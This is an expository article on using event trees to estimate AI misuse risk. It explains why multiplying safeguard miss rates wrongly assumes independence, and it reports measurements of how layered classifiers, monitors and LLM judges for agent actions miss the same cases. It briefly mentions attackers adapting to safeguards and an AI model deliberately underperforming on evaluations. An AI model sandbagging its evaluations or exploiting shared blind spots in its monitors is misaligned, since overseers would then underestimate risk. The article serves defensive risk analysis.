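# Adaptive attackers and correlated failures in event trees for AI risk

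## What an event tree calculates and where independence enters

Event tree analysis is a method of estimating how often a chain of events ends in harm. An analyst starts from one triggering event, such as a flood or a burst pipe, draws a branch for each thing that could happen next, and puts a probability on every branch. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along a path to get that path's probability. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of the method (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The study was part of a broader approach, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for reactors and have since applied to spacecraft, chemical plants and dams.

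Researchers have started to build models of this kind for AI, for instance in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In a typical misuse case, someone seeks a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and must get past several safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop misuse. If each safeguard stops most attempts, multiplying their failure rates gives a very small number. The credibility of that number depends on where the failure rates came from.

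### The parts of a tree

The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Event Trees* (2019), a chapter of a manual for engineers who assess dams and levees, describes the method in a way that applies easily to other subjects. A tree begins with an initiating event, which for a dam is usually a flood or an earthquake, and then splits at a series of nodes. Each node represents an uncertainty, such as whether a crack forms in the embankment, and the branches leaving it represent the possible outcomes. The branches at a node must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to one, which gives the analyst a quick check on the inputs. Each path through the tree ends in an end state, such as "dam fails while people are downstream".

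Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path, and adding the probabilities of all paths that lead to the same outcome gives the probability of that outcome. In the guide's sample tree, the annual flood falls in the first of two size ranges with probability 90%, the dam then fails in one particular way with probability 0.2%, and the first of two exposure scenarios (roughly, who is in the water's way) applies with probability 60%. Multiplying these gives 0.108%. Three other paths in the same flood range also end in failure, and the probabilities of all four add up to 0.27%.

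A flood range fits neatly into an annual probability. Attempts to misuse an AI service can happen hundreds of times a year, so there the tree starts from a frequency instead:

harmful events per year = (initiating events per year) × (product of the branch probabilities on the path to harm)

The guide defines a branch probability as the probability of the event on that branch, given that everything to its left in the tree has already occurred.

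### A worked example

A hypothetical company sells access to a language model. All numbers in this example are invented. The service faces 200 serious misuse attempts a year and has three safeguards. Account screening checks who the user is. An input classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, checks the user's input. An output monitor checks the model's replies. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. The company estimates the miss rates at 0.2 for the screening, 0.1 for the classifier and 0.1 for the monitor. An attempt that passes all three leads to harm with probability 0.05.

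| Where the attempt ends (invented numbers) | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Account screening stops it | 200 × 0.8 | 160 |
| Input classifier stops it | 200 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 36 |
| Output monitor stops it | 200 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 3.6 |
| It passes all three, no harm follows | 200 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.38 |
| It passes all three, harm follows | 200 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.02 |

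The five rows add up to 200. People would quote the last one, which gives 0.02 harmful events a year, or one every fifty years on average. That figure is reassuring and the multiplication is correct, but the company measured each miss rate separately, and the calculation requires each rate after the first to be conditional on the earlier misses.

### Conditional probability and the independence shortcut

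Call the event that screening misses an attempt A, the event that the classifier misses it B, and the event that the monitor misses it C. The probability that all three happen is

P(A,B,C) = P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A,B)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any three events at all, however tangled together they are. It does no more than count survivors. Of 200 attempts, a share P(A) gets past the screening. Of *those*, a share P(B|A) gets past the classifier. Of the ones still left, a share P(C|A,B) gets past the monitor. The order does not have to follow the clock, either. As the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out, each branch is conditional on whatever stands before it in the tree, regardless of timing, so an analyst can arrange the events to suit the available information.

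Independence is a separate claim, and a much stronger one. Two events are independent if knowing that one happened does not change the probability of the other. If the three misses are independent, P(B|A) is the same number as P(B), P(C|A,B) is the same as P(C), and the chain rule shrinks to

P(A,B,C) = P(A) P(B) P(C)

This second formula produced 0.02. So an event tree requires conditional probabilities, not independence. Analysts assume independence as a shortcut when they have only a stand-alone figure for each step.

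Suppose the team behind the classifier tests it on 1,000 harmful requests and finds that it misses 100. This measures P(B) well, but those requests never went through the account screening. The tree needs the miss rate among the 40 attempts a year that have already beaten the screening. That rate may be higher, because people who can fake a convincing account may also be better at disguising a request. Suppose the classifier misses 0.3 of their attempts and only 0.05 of everyone else's. Its overall miss rate is still 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the team's test would give the same result. But the tree would now give 200 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.06 harmful events a year, three times the first answer.

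The error from assuming independence depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that get past every safeguard. Under independence, this rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. If the three safeguards' failures overlap as much as possible, so that everything the classifier misses also gets past the other two, it is 0.1. If at least one safeguard stops every case, it is zero. With the harm probability held at 0.05, the same three stand-alone miss rates are therefore compatible with anything from zero to one harmful event a year. Assuming independence gives 0.02 events a year, but the stand-alone measurements provide no reason to prefer that figure to any other in the range.

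The difference between assuming independent failures and assuming correlated ones grows as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. A real system probably falls between these extremes, but the range is so wide that an estimate is of little use until someone has examined how much the failures overlap.

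Dam engineers face a similar problem. The Bureau of Reclamation warns that in a detailed tree it is hard to remember that each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Its example is internal erosion, where water carries soil away from inside an embankment. Someone estimating whether the erosion will continue has to suppose that the flaw exists and that erosion has already begun, even if both are very improbable. Similarly, someone estimating how the AI service's output monitor would do has to suppose that the attempt has already beaten the screening and the classifier. The last factor, 0.05, applies to people who got through all three safeguards, and they are probably more capable than the average person who tries.

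The guide also cautions against trees in which the estimated risk depends on how many branches the analyst drew. Splitting one step into two shouldn't change the product of the probabilities if each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps, but it easily can if each is estimated on its own. For example, a company could split its output monitor into two monitors built on the same training data, enter 0.1 for each, and reduce its estimated risk by a factor of ten without stopping any more attempts.

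The independence assumption persists because it is convenient. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that analysts can estimate independent causes of failure one at a time and calculate the risk from the results. It adds that models often leave out probabilistic dependence. Estimating conditional probabilities takes more work. The company would have to run real or simulated attempts through all three safeguards in sequence, and it would need many attempts because only a few would reach the monitor. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume independence, though the assumption is rarely justified.

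### Three ways the multiplication goes wrong

The figure of 0.02 can fail in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Safeguards can miss the same cases. For example, a request written in an obscure dialect might get past both the input classifier and the output monitor if neither was trained on that dialect. Such failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, which makes P(C|A,B) larger than P(C).

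An adaptive attacker observes the safeguards and changes target, method or timing in response. For example, attackers who notice that the screening flags new accounts can buy old ones, and the miss rate of 0.2 that the company measured in the spring then no longer applies. Adaptive attackers can change any number in the tree, including the 200 at the start.

One flaw can cause failures in many deployments (installations or running instances of a model), because a phrasing that defeats the model in one deployment will tend to work in every other that shares its weights. The yearly average may still be correct, but the harmful events may be clustered instead of spread out. An average of 0.02 events a year fits both one event every fifty years and fifty events in a single year out of 2,500, and a regulator or an insurer would care a good deal about the difference.

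### Why the method suited reactors

The reactor engineers' method suited their problem. Jackson and colleagues note that classical PRA assumes an analyst can identify in advance the ways a system can fail, which is reasonable for equipment with known parts and known operating limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Procedures Guide* (1983) gives a sample tree that starts with a broken coolant pipe in a simple imaginary reactor. Four things can then work or fail: the system that shuts the reactor down, emergency pump A, emergency pump B, and the removal of leftover heat. That allows sixteen combinations. Many differ only in ways that don't affect the outcome (if pump A works, pump B isn't needed), and only four paths to a damaged core remain for closer study.

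Records of past pump breakdowns are useful for predicting future ones because pumps don't choose how to fail. A pump doesn't time its failure for when the other pump is out for maintenance, and publishing its failure rate doesn't change its behaviour.

Two pumps can still fail together if they draw power from the same electrical supply or a fire reaches both. Engineers call this common-cause failure: several components fail through one shared cause. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines, alike in design, manufacture, workload and surroundings, which are more likely to fail together than their independent failure rates would suggest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its guide that overlooking such failures can throw a risk estimate off by many orders of magnitude, and it offers several methods for including them in the tree.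 Multiplying stand-alone failure rates was therefore already a known mistake in the field that named the method, even with no attacker involved.

Those methods carry over fairly well to AI safeguards that share a blind spot. They help much less against attackers who adapt, because fires occur at a roughly stable rate, while an attacker's choice of route depends on the defences. Nuclear regulators deal with deliberate attack partly by specifying the attacker they assume, in an official description called a design basis threat, rather than by estimating how likely an attack is. Risk analysts still use event trees for such cases. The National Academies report that the US Department of Homeland Security uses them to study nuclear terrorism, and they describe separate models of the adversary based on its knowledge, goals and resources. An analyst who puts an adaptive attacker into a tree needs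 that information to assign meaningful branch probabilities.

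## Finding the independence assumptions in an AI risk model

Risk modellers rarely state where they assume independence, so a reviewer usually has to work it out by listing everything the model multiplies and asking what the person who supplied each number took as given. The nine models of AI-enabled cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* are well suited to this because their builders at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the models' structure, the way they questioned experts and a long list of the shortcuts they took.

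### How SaferAI's models work

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method behind the nine models. Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. All nine use the same basic formula:

expected damage per year = (number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker per year) × (probability that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per successful attack)

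In an event tree, the first two factors give the frequency of the initiating event, the third is a product of branch probabilities, and the fourth is the dollar value of the end state.

The team broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access to a network or moving through it to other machines. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The attacker must therefore succeed at every step, although some steps offer a choice of methods.

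The team first estimated each factor for attackers who get no help from AI, using incident statistics and case studies. It then asked experts how AI would change the numbers. Typically, it asked how likely a given group of attackers would be to succeed at a step with an AI model's help if a particular test problem was the hardest the model could solve. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

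A single model required 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine human experts covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. It fits a probability distribution to each estimate, then repeatedly draws one value for every factor and multiplies the values together. The output is a range of possible annual losses, which shows how uncertain the experts were.

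### Conditional steps and independent factors

The attack steps come closest to what an event tree needs. SaferAI asked for the probability of success at each step given success at the previous step and the AI model's benchmark score, P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B). The chain rule calls for P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), which conditions on all the earlier steps. SaferAI argues that the shorter version is enough because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. That works if "success at the previous step" means that the attacker has succeeded at every step so far. An expert who considers only the previous step will imagine too weak an attacker and give too low a probability.

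Another dependence arises because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Conditioning each step's probability on the model's benchmark score accounts for part of this dependence.

Modelers also leave out some dependencies deliberately. Murray and colleagues follow several rules to keep their models from becoming too complicated, and one is to avoid steps that introduce dependencies, meaning steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. This rule makes the experts' job manageable, but the omitted dependencies still exist in reality, so a reviewer should ask what the builders left out.

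For example, some of the models give reconnaissance (the attacker's research on the target) a success probability of 100%, because an attacker whose research failed would never launch the attack. But the quality of the research still varies, and better research improves both the choice of victim and the phishing email. The team relies on its experts to allow for this when they estimate the later steps. Research quality is then a hidden variable that affects several numbers the simulation treats as independent. The models also count each step only as a success or failure, so an attacker who breaks in but leaves traces counts the same as one who breaks in cleanly, even though the first will probably have more trouble later.

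Where an attacker can try two methods and needs only one to work, the models do assume independence outright:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) P(B)

Suppose each of the two methods works with probability 0.3 (an invented number). The formula gives a 0.51 chance that at least one works. If the same weakness in the target decides both, so that they succeed or fail together, the right answer is 0.3, and assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances. When every step must succeed, a shared cause instead makes the true probability higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. A reviewer therefore can't take for granted that assuming independence always underestimates risk.

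The four main factors are not conditioned on each other. Murray and colleagues write that they don't measure the covariance between the number of attackers and their probability of success (how much the two rise and fall together), although one could expect more people to try an attack that works more often. Jakub Kryś, one of the builders of the cyber models, said more broadly in a forum discussion that the models assume "all parameters are independent". This is compatible with the conditional attack steps, because an expert can estimate a probability on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded, and the simulation can still draw that probability independently of the other parameters.

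The cost of ignoring the covariance follows from a standard identity. For an uncertain number of attempts N and an uncertain success probability p,

average of (N × p) = (average of N) × (average of p) + covariance of N and p

The invented AI service from the previous section gets 200 attempts a year, with a joint miss rate of 0.002 and a 0.05 probability that an attempt which gets through causes harm. Suppose the company is unsure about the first two numbers. In a quiet year it gets 100 attempts and misses 0.001 of them. In a bad year, when a working trick is going round, it gets 300 attempts and misses 0.003 of them. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, the averages are still 200 and 0.002, and multiplying them by 0.05 gives 0.02 harmful events a year. But the true average is half of (100 × 0.001 + 300 × 0.003) × 0.05, or 0.025, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by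 a fifth.

The gap grows when more factors move together. As a sensible precaution, SaferAI draws all the factors in each run from the same expert, so a pessimist's high attacker count stays with that pessimist's high damage figure. But each factor is still drawn independently from that expert's distribution for it, so a high draw for one factor doesn't make a high draw for another more likely.

Suppose the invented company thinks the number of attempts and each of its three miss rates are equally likely to be half or one and a half times its estimate. If the simulation draws the four values separately, the average stays at 0.02 events a year, with a one-in-sixteen chance that all four are high, which would mean about 0.10 events a year. If one cause, such as a more skilled group of users, sets all four, the average rises to 0.051 and the chance of 0.10 rises to one in two, even though each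 individual estimate is the same.

The cyber models also leave out safeguards on the AI itself. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to its abilities, because people were still getting round the safeguards of leading AI models when the team did its work in 2025. The team suggests that later versions could include the probability of getting such access as a multiplier. Anyone who does this will need to estimate that probability for the specific attackers in the risk model, because a gang that can run a ransomware operation is probably better than the average user at getting round a refusal.

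### Would experts do better without the model?

In a comment on SaferAI's forum post about the project, a user named Fabien asked whether it would be more accurate to show cybersecurity experts an AI system, tell them what it can do, and ask them to estimate the total annual damage. Fabien guessed that it would. The number of attacks rises sharply when an attack is very profitable, and defenders who are losing a lot of money improve their defences. Multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the success rate leaves out both effects, but an expert estimating the total might account for them.

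Kryś agreed about the effects. He wrote that the team could represent them with copulas, functions that link separate distributions so that high values of one tend to go with high values of another. But experts would also have to estimate the copulas' parameters, and he wasn't sure that the gain would outweigh the harm if they estimated them badly.

He also wasn't convinced that asking for the total would help. Experts had told the team that narrow questions are easier to think about. A standard textbook on the subject cites studies in favour of breaking questions down, though Kryś noted that these are old and may not apply here. Experts often disagree about what even a narrow question means, and they might all imagine different attacks if asked about total damage. A single total also doesn't show which part of the attack a defender should work on, which is one of the main things the models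 are meant to find out.

Fabien didn't think that easier agreement on narrow questions counted in favour of a model built from them. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, then they disagree about the model, and using the organisers' model hides that disagreement. Fabien cared more about whether a model includes every consideration that could drastically change the answer, such as the easiest targets running out, governments stepping in once losses become very high, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software.

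The SaferAI side replied that narrow questions make it possible to tell real disagreement from misunderstanding. It also said that the models' biggest drawback for now is probably that they are static. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to calibrate the detailed models, but it had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

Neither side had a direct comparison to cite, so the dispute remains open. Some of SaferAI's own observations support the critic. Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a step into parts can leave out possibilities that an expert would have allowed for implicitly, and that the parts may not form a coherent attack. In the ransomware study, the experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. The number of attackers is one of the terms most likely to change with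 profit.

However, nobody can audit a single total. If an expert answers "$2 billion", a reviewer can't tell from the figure alone whether the expert thought about how defenders would respond. The most useful approach is probably the one SaferAI hopes to try, which uses the total as a check on the model's estimate. A large gap between the two would give a reviewer a reason to look for a missing dependence, though it wouldn't show where the dependence is.

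### What a conditional formula leaves to the analyst

Some frameworks avoid the independence assumption on paper. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a workbook in which assessors describe a route to harm, estimate each step and place the result in a broad band of likelihood. As a simplified example they give

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

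This is the chain rule again, so it holds whether or not the steps are independent. The last term can omit "exists" because a capability must exist to be misused.

The analyst still has to find conditional probabilities, because the upright bar doesn't make a number conditional. If someone fills the third slot with a general figure for how often cyberattacks cause harm, the calculation assumes independence despite its notation. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps and how often opportunities for each step arise, but the formula covers neither. They mention Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of conditional probabilities, as a way to connect related routes. They also list correlated failures across several AI systems as a problem that still needs methods.

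The first term needs particular care because it is a single probability shared by all attempts, not a rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and people make 200 attempts a year to use it. Then there is a 10% chance that all 200 attempts involve a capable model and a 90% chance that none do. The average is 20 a year, as it would be if each attempt had its own 10% chance, but the attempts are far from independent.

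Dependence can move a result from one of the workbook's likelihood bands to another, even though the bands step down by orders of magnitude. Bands that broad are reasonable when evidence is thin. The invented service's joint miss rate could be 1 in 500 or as high as 1 in 10, depending on how much its safeguards' failures overlap. The workbook's top band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, so the higher rate falls just inside it and the lower one falls below it.

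### Independence among arguments

The same assumption appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers have tried to assign a probability to each claim in such an argument and combine the probabilities into an overall level of confidence. Murray and colleagues, drawing on two earlier papers, report that high confidence in the main conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often rest on a doubtful assumption that the arguments are independent.

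The direction of the error again depends on whether the conclusion needs all of the claims or only one. Suppose a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.99 (all numbers in this paragraph are invented). If the claims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.904. If they are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.99, so assuming independence made the estimate too low. Now suppose a developer has two arguments for the same conclusion, either of which would be enough, and each has a 0.1 chance of being unsound. If the arguments are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01. If both rest on one evaluation, and a fault in it would undermine both, the chance could be as high as 0.1. This second error matters more for safety, because developers add backup arguments to gain confidence, and assuming independence overstates how much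 they should gain.

Faulty evaluations are a realistic shared cause of error. SaferAI's risk models take benchmark results as inputs, and those results may understate what an AI model can do, either because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its capabilities or because it deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues warn that this would make all the risk models underestimate risk at once, and they expect its probability to outweigh any other parameter if someone adds it to the calculation. A reviewer who checks each risk model separately could easily miss this problem.

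### An audit list

A reviewer can apply four checks to any model that multiplies probabilities. It helps to first write the whole calculation on one line, with the source of each number underneath.

1. Which pairs of terms share a cause? Put the terms along both sides of a grid and write in each cell anything that would push both terms up. The invented service has five terms (the attempts, three miss rates and the chance of harm), which makes ten pairs, and attackers' skill alone could link six of them. Look for shared causes among the estimators too. SaferAI's five simulated specialists were all the same language model, and on the one scenario that both groups estimated, their answers varied less than the human experts' did. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

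2. Which terms can an attacker observe? For each term, ask what a persistent outsider could learn by trying, and what that person would do next. Users of the invented service see at once when it refuses a request, and they notice when it closes an account. They can therefore practise against the input classifier and the account screening, and the number of attempts may grow once word gets round that one succeeded. Put a date on every such figure. Do the same for terms that defenders would change after a loss.

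3. Which figures came from stand-alone tests? Next to each figure, write down whose attempts the testers measured, and compare them with the attempts that reach that step in the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues imagine a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, that gets past a safety filter 30% of the time under certain conditions. They would have the assessor check those conditions and then record the result as partial evidence. In the invented service, the assessor would also need to know whether the testers resemble the people who have already beaten the account screening.

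4. Did the simulation draw uncertain inputs separately? The code may answer this more clearly than the written description. If it did, run the simulation again with all the inputs high together or low together, and compare both the average and the upper end of the range. If the decision would be the same either way, the dependence can wait. If it wouldn't, as might happen when the invented company's estimate goes from 0.02 to 0.051 events a year, ask for evidence of how the inputs move together before anyone relies on the average.

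## Measuring whether safeguards miss the same cases

The invented company's input classifier and output monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests, so the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The company can remove much of its uncertainty with one experiment that runs both on the same harmful requests and measures how many both miss.

### One set of cases for every safeguard

The analyst collects harmful cases that the safeguards should stop and asks people to check the labels. The analyst then runs every safeguard on every case, even cases that another safeguard has already stopped, and records each miss. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate should be close to the product of the separate miss rates.

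Suppose the company does this with 1,000 harmful requests.

| Invented result for 1,000 harmful requests | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 68 | 10 |
| Only the classifier misses | 32 | 90 |
| Only the monitor misses | 32 | 90 |
| Both catch | 868 | 810 |

Each safeguard still misses 100 requests, so the separate tests were accurate. But both miss the same 68, nearly seven times as many as expected if their misses were independent. If the account screening's misses are independent of the other two safeguards' misses, which this test didn't check, the tree now gives 200 × 0.2 × 0.068 × 0.05 = 0.136 harmful events a year. That is about one every seven years instead of one every fifty.

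Checking the screening as well would take more than a list of requests, because screening depends on who is asking. Each case would have to be a whole attempt, with an account, a history and a request. The analyst would also have to count the cases that all three safeguards miss, because that number can't be worked out from the figures for pairs. If three safeguards each miss 10% of cases and every pair misses 6.8% together, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 6.8%.

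Joint misses are rare when safeguards are good, so the test needs many cases. A company that ran 100 requests and saw no joint miss could not rule out a true rate of nearly 3%, about three times the rate expected in this example if the safeguards failed independently.

Labelling errors also matter more than usual here. If someone has labelled a harmless request as harmful, good safeguards will all let it through, and it will look like a joint miss. Ten such errors in 1,000 cases would produce as many joint misses as we would expect in total if the safeguards failed independently. Reading every joint miss by hand is worthwhile, and feasible because there are so few.

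### The correlation between misses

The usual measure of overlap is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of ones and zeros, with a one for each miss. It is zero when the misses are independent, positive when they coincide more often than that, and negative when they tend to fall on different cases. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

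This equation holds exactly for any two safeguards that process the same cases. The first term on the right is the prediction under independence, and the second is the correction. For the classifier and the monitor, the equation becomes 0.068 = 0.01 + φ × 0.09, so φ is 0.64.

The same φ raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable. If φ = 0.3, two safeguards that each miss half of all cases will both miss the same 32.5% of cases, compared with 25% under independence. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of cases will both miss the same 0.31%, about thirty times the 0.01% expected under independence. A reviewer who sees a "weak" correlation between two very reliable safeguards should do this calculation before dismissing it.

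φ also has an upper limit, which is below 1 whenever the two miss rates differ. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the limit is

φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

φ can reach 1 only if both safeguards miss the same number of cases. With miss rates of 0.1 for the classifier and 0.2 for the account screening, the highest possible φ is 0.67, which occurs when everything the classifier misses also gets past the screening. This limit can be far lower when one safeguard is much better than the other, so φ should always appear next to its limit.

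### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, translates the joint miss rate into a number that is easier to interpret. It gives the number of independent safeguards of average strength that would produce the same joint miss rate:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For two safeguards, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The measure equals exactly 2 if the safeguards are independent. For the invented classifier and monitor, it is ln(0.068) / ln(0.1) = 1.17, so together they give the company little more protection than one safeguard would.

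The lowest possible value is 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For the classifier and the account screening it is 1.18, because even with complete overlap the pair misses only what the better safeguard misses, which is less than their average. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside each result. The measure also doesn't reflect how good the safeguards are. Two independent safeguards that each miss 90% of cases score a perfect 2, although together they miss 81%.

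Research on panels of AI judges uses another "effective number", which measures how much an average of votes gains from adding voters. An event tree instead needs the probability that every safeguard fails at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. Using a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) for k judges, Kohli found that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. Applying Yang's formula to that joint failure rate makes the nine models worth about 2.6 layers, so the two measures aren't interchangeable even on the same data.

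### Hard cases alone can cause correlation

Two safeguards can have a high φ without sharing a flaw such as the same training data. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for systems that run several separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. Engineers had hoped that the versions would fail independently because different teams had written them.

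Let θ(x) be the share of all programs a team might write that fail on input x. It measures how hard that input is. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first part is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins whose chance of tails is 0.4 under some conditions and 0.6 under others. Neither coin affects the other, and each comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

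The same argument applies to safeguards, with harmful cases in place of inputs. Suppose 90% of the invented company's cases are easy and 10% are hard. Each safeguard misses an easy case with probability 0.02 and a hard case with probability 0.82. Within each group, the misses are independent.

- Each safeguard misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of cases.
- Both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of cases.

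This reproduces the company's test result without assuming that the safeguards share training data or any other flaw. A third safeguard with the same pattern would lower the joint miss rate only to 5.5%, because almost all the cases that get past the first two are hard, and the third would miss 82% of those too.

Even a little variation in how difficult inputs are can matter a lot when safety targets are strict. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed an assumed population of programs in which an average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. On about 99% of inputs, no program failed, and even the hardest inputs caused only a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty it needs seventeen. Experiments have since found that separately written programs do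 fail on the same inputs.

The result is an average over programs drawn at random, and a particular pair can do better. Someone choosing safeguards can look for ones that tend to miss different cases. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to versions that teams develop by diverse methods, and showed that this diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. In the invented example, suppose the classifier's hard tenth and the monitor's hard tenth don't overlap. Each still misses 10% of cases, but together they miss only about 0.4%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Because the individual miss rates haven't changed, only testing both safeguards on the same cases could distinguish this pair from the one that misses 6.8%.

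A joint miss has the same effect in the event tree whether the case was hard or the safeguards share a flaw, because the attempt gets through either way. The cause does affect how the company should respond. If the safeguards share a gap in their training data, retraining one of them on new data may fix the problem. If some cases are hard for anything that reads text, the company needs a safeguard that checks something other than text.

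### A rule layer and model judges

Yang's study is close to the test described above. It is about AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands, and the gates that check each action before it happens. A careless or compromised agent could delete a company's database in one step, so developers often put several gates in a row.

Yang assembled 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the gates should block. One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns, with no AI model. The other four were judges, language models that read an action and decide whether to allow it. The table shows two of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus and the rule layer with Opus.

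| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and model judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Two model judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives a good estimate of the joint miss rate for one pair and a very poor one for the other, even though the separate rates are similar. The 95% interval for the two judges runs from about 3.5% to 7.4%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Judges from different companies did little better. Yang later added a DeepSeek model, and its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 layers.

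A gate's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it adds. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but at least one of the judges was already stopping every block case it newly caught. The company in the example could make the same mistake by paying for a better classifier that improves only on requests the monitor would have caught.

#### What counts as a miss

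The gates could also return "review", which passes the action to a human. Yang scored every result under two rules. PRIMARY, the rule used for the figures in the table, counts "review" as a catch, while STRICT counts it as a failure to stop the action.

The choice between the PRIMARY and STRICT rules changed five of the study's conclusions. One judge, GPT-5.5, answered "review" on 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate was 1.4% under PRIMARY, the best of the four judges, but an ordinary 9.8% under STRICT. Adding it to the other three judges seemed to catch 21 more cases, but it had only asked for a review on 8 of those. The main contrast held under both rules. Under STRICT, a pair of judges was worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rule layer paired with a judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09.

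The right rule for a service depends on whether a human is there to review the action. An analyst can avoid choosing between the rules by giving "review" its own branch in the event tree, followed by a node for whether the reviewer stops the action. The tree then also needs the reviewer's miss rate, measured on the cases that reach the reviewer.

#### How far the result carries

Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from hard cases. Yang rated each case's difficulty by how many of the other gates missed it, then measured how much of the pair's excess joint failure remained among cases of similar difficulty. The estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which gates were used for the rating and how "review" was counted. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share, and warns against treating the remainder as proof of a shared flaw.

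Yang found no correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but did not establish that there is none. The seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint-miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The rule layer's developers had also tuned or patched it on most of the cases. On the 87 block cases from an area its rules were not written for, it missed 53%, and the data were too few to separate the two kinds of pair. On a collection of risky code from another team, where every gate missed most cases, the pairs that included the rule layer were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

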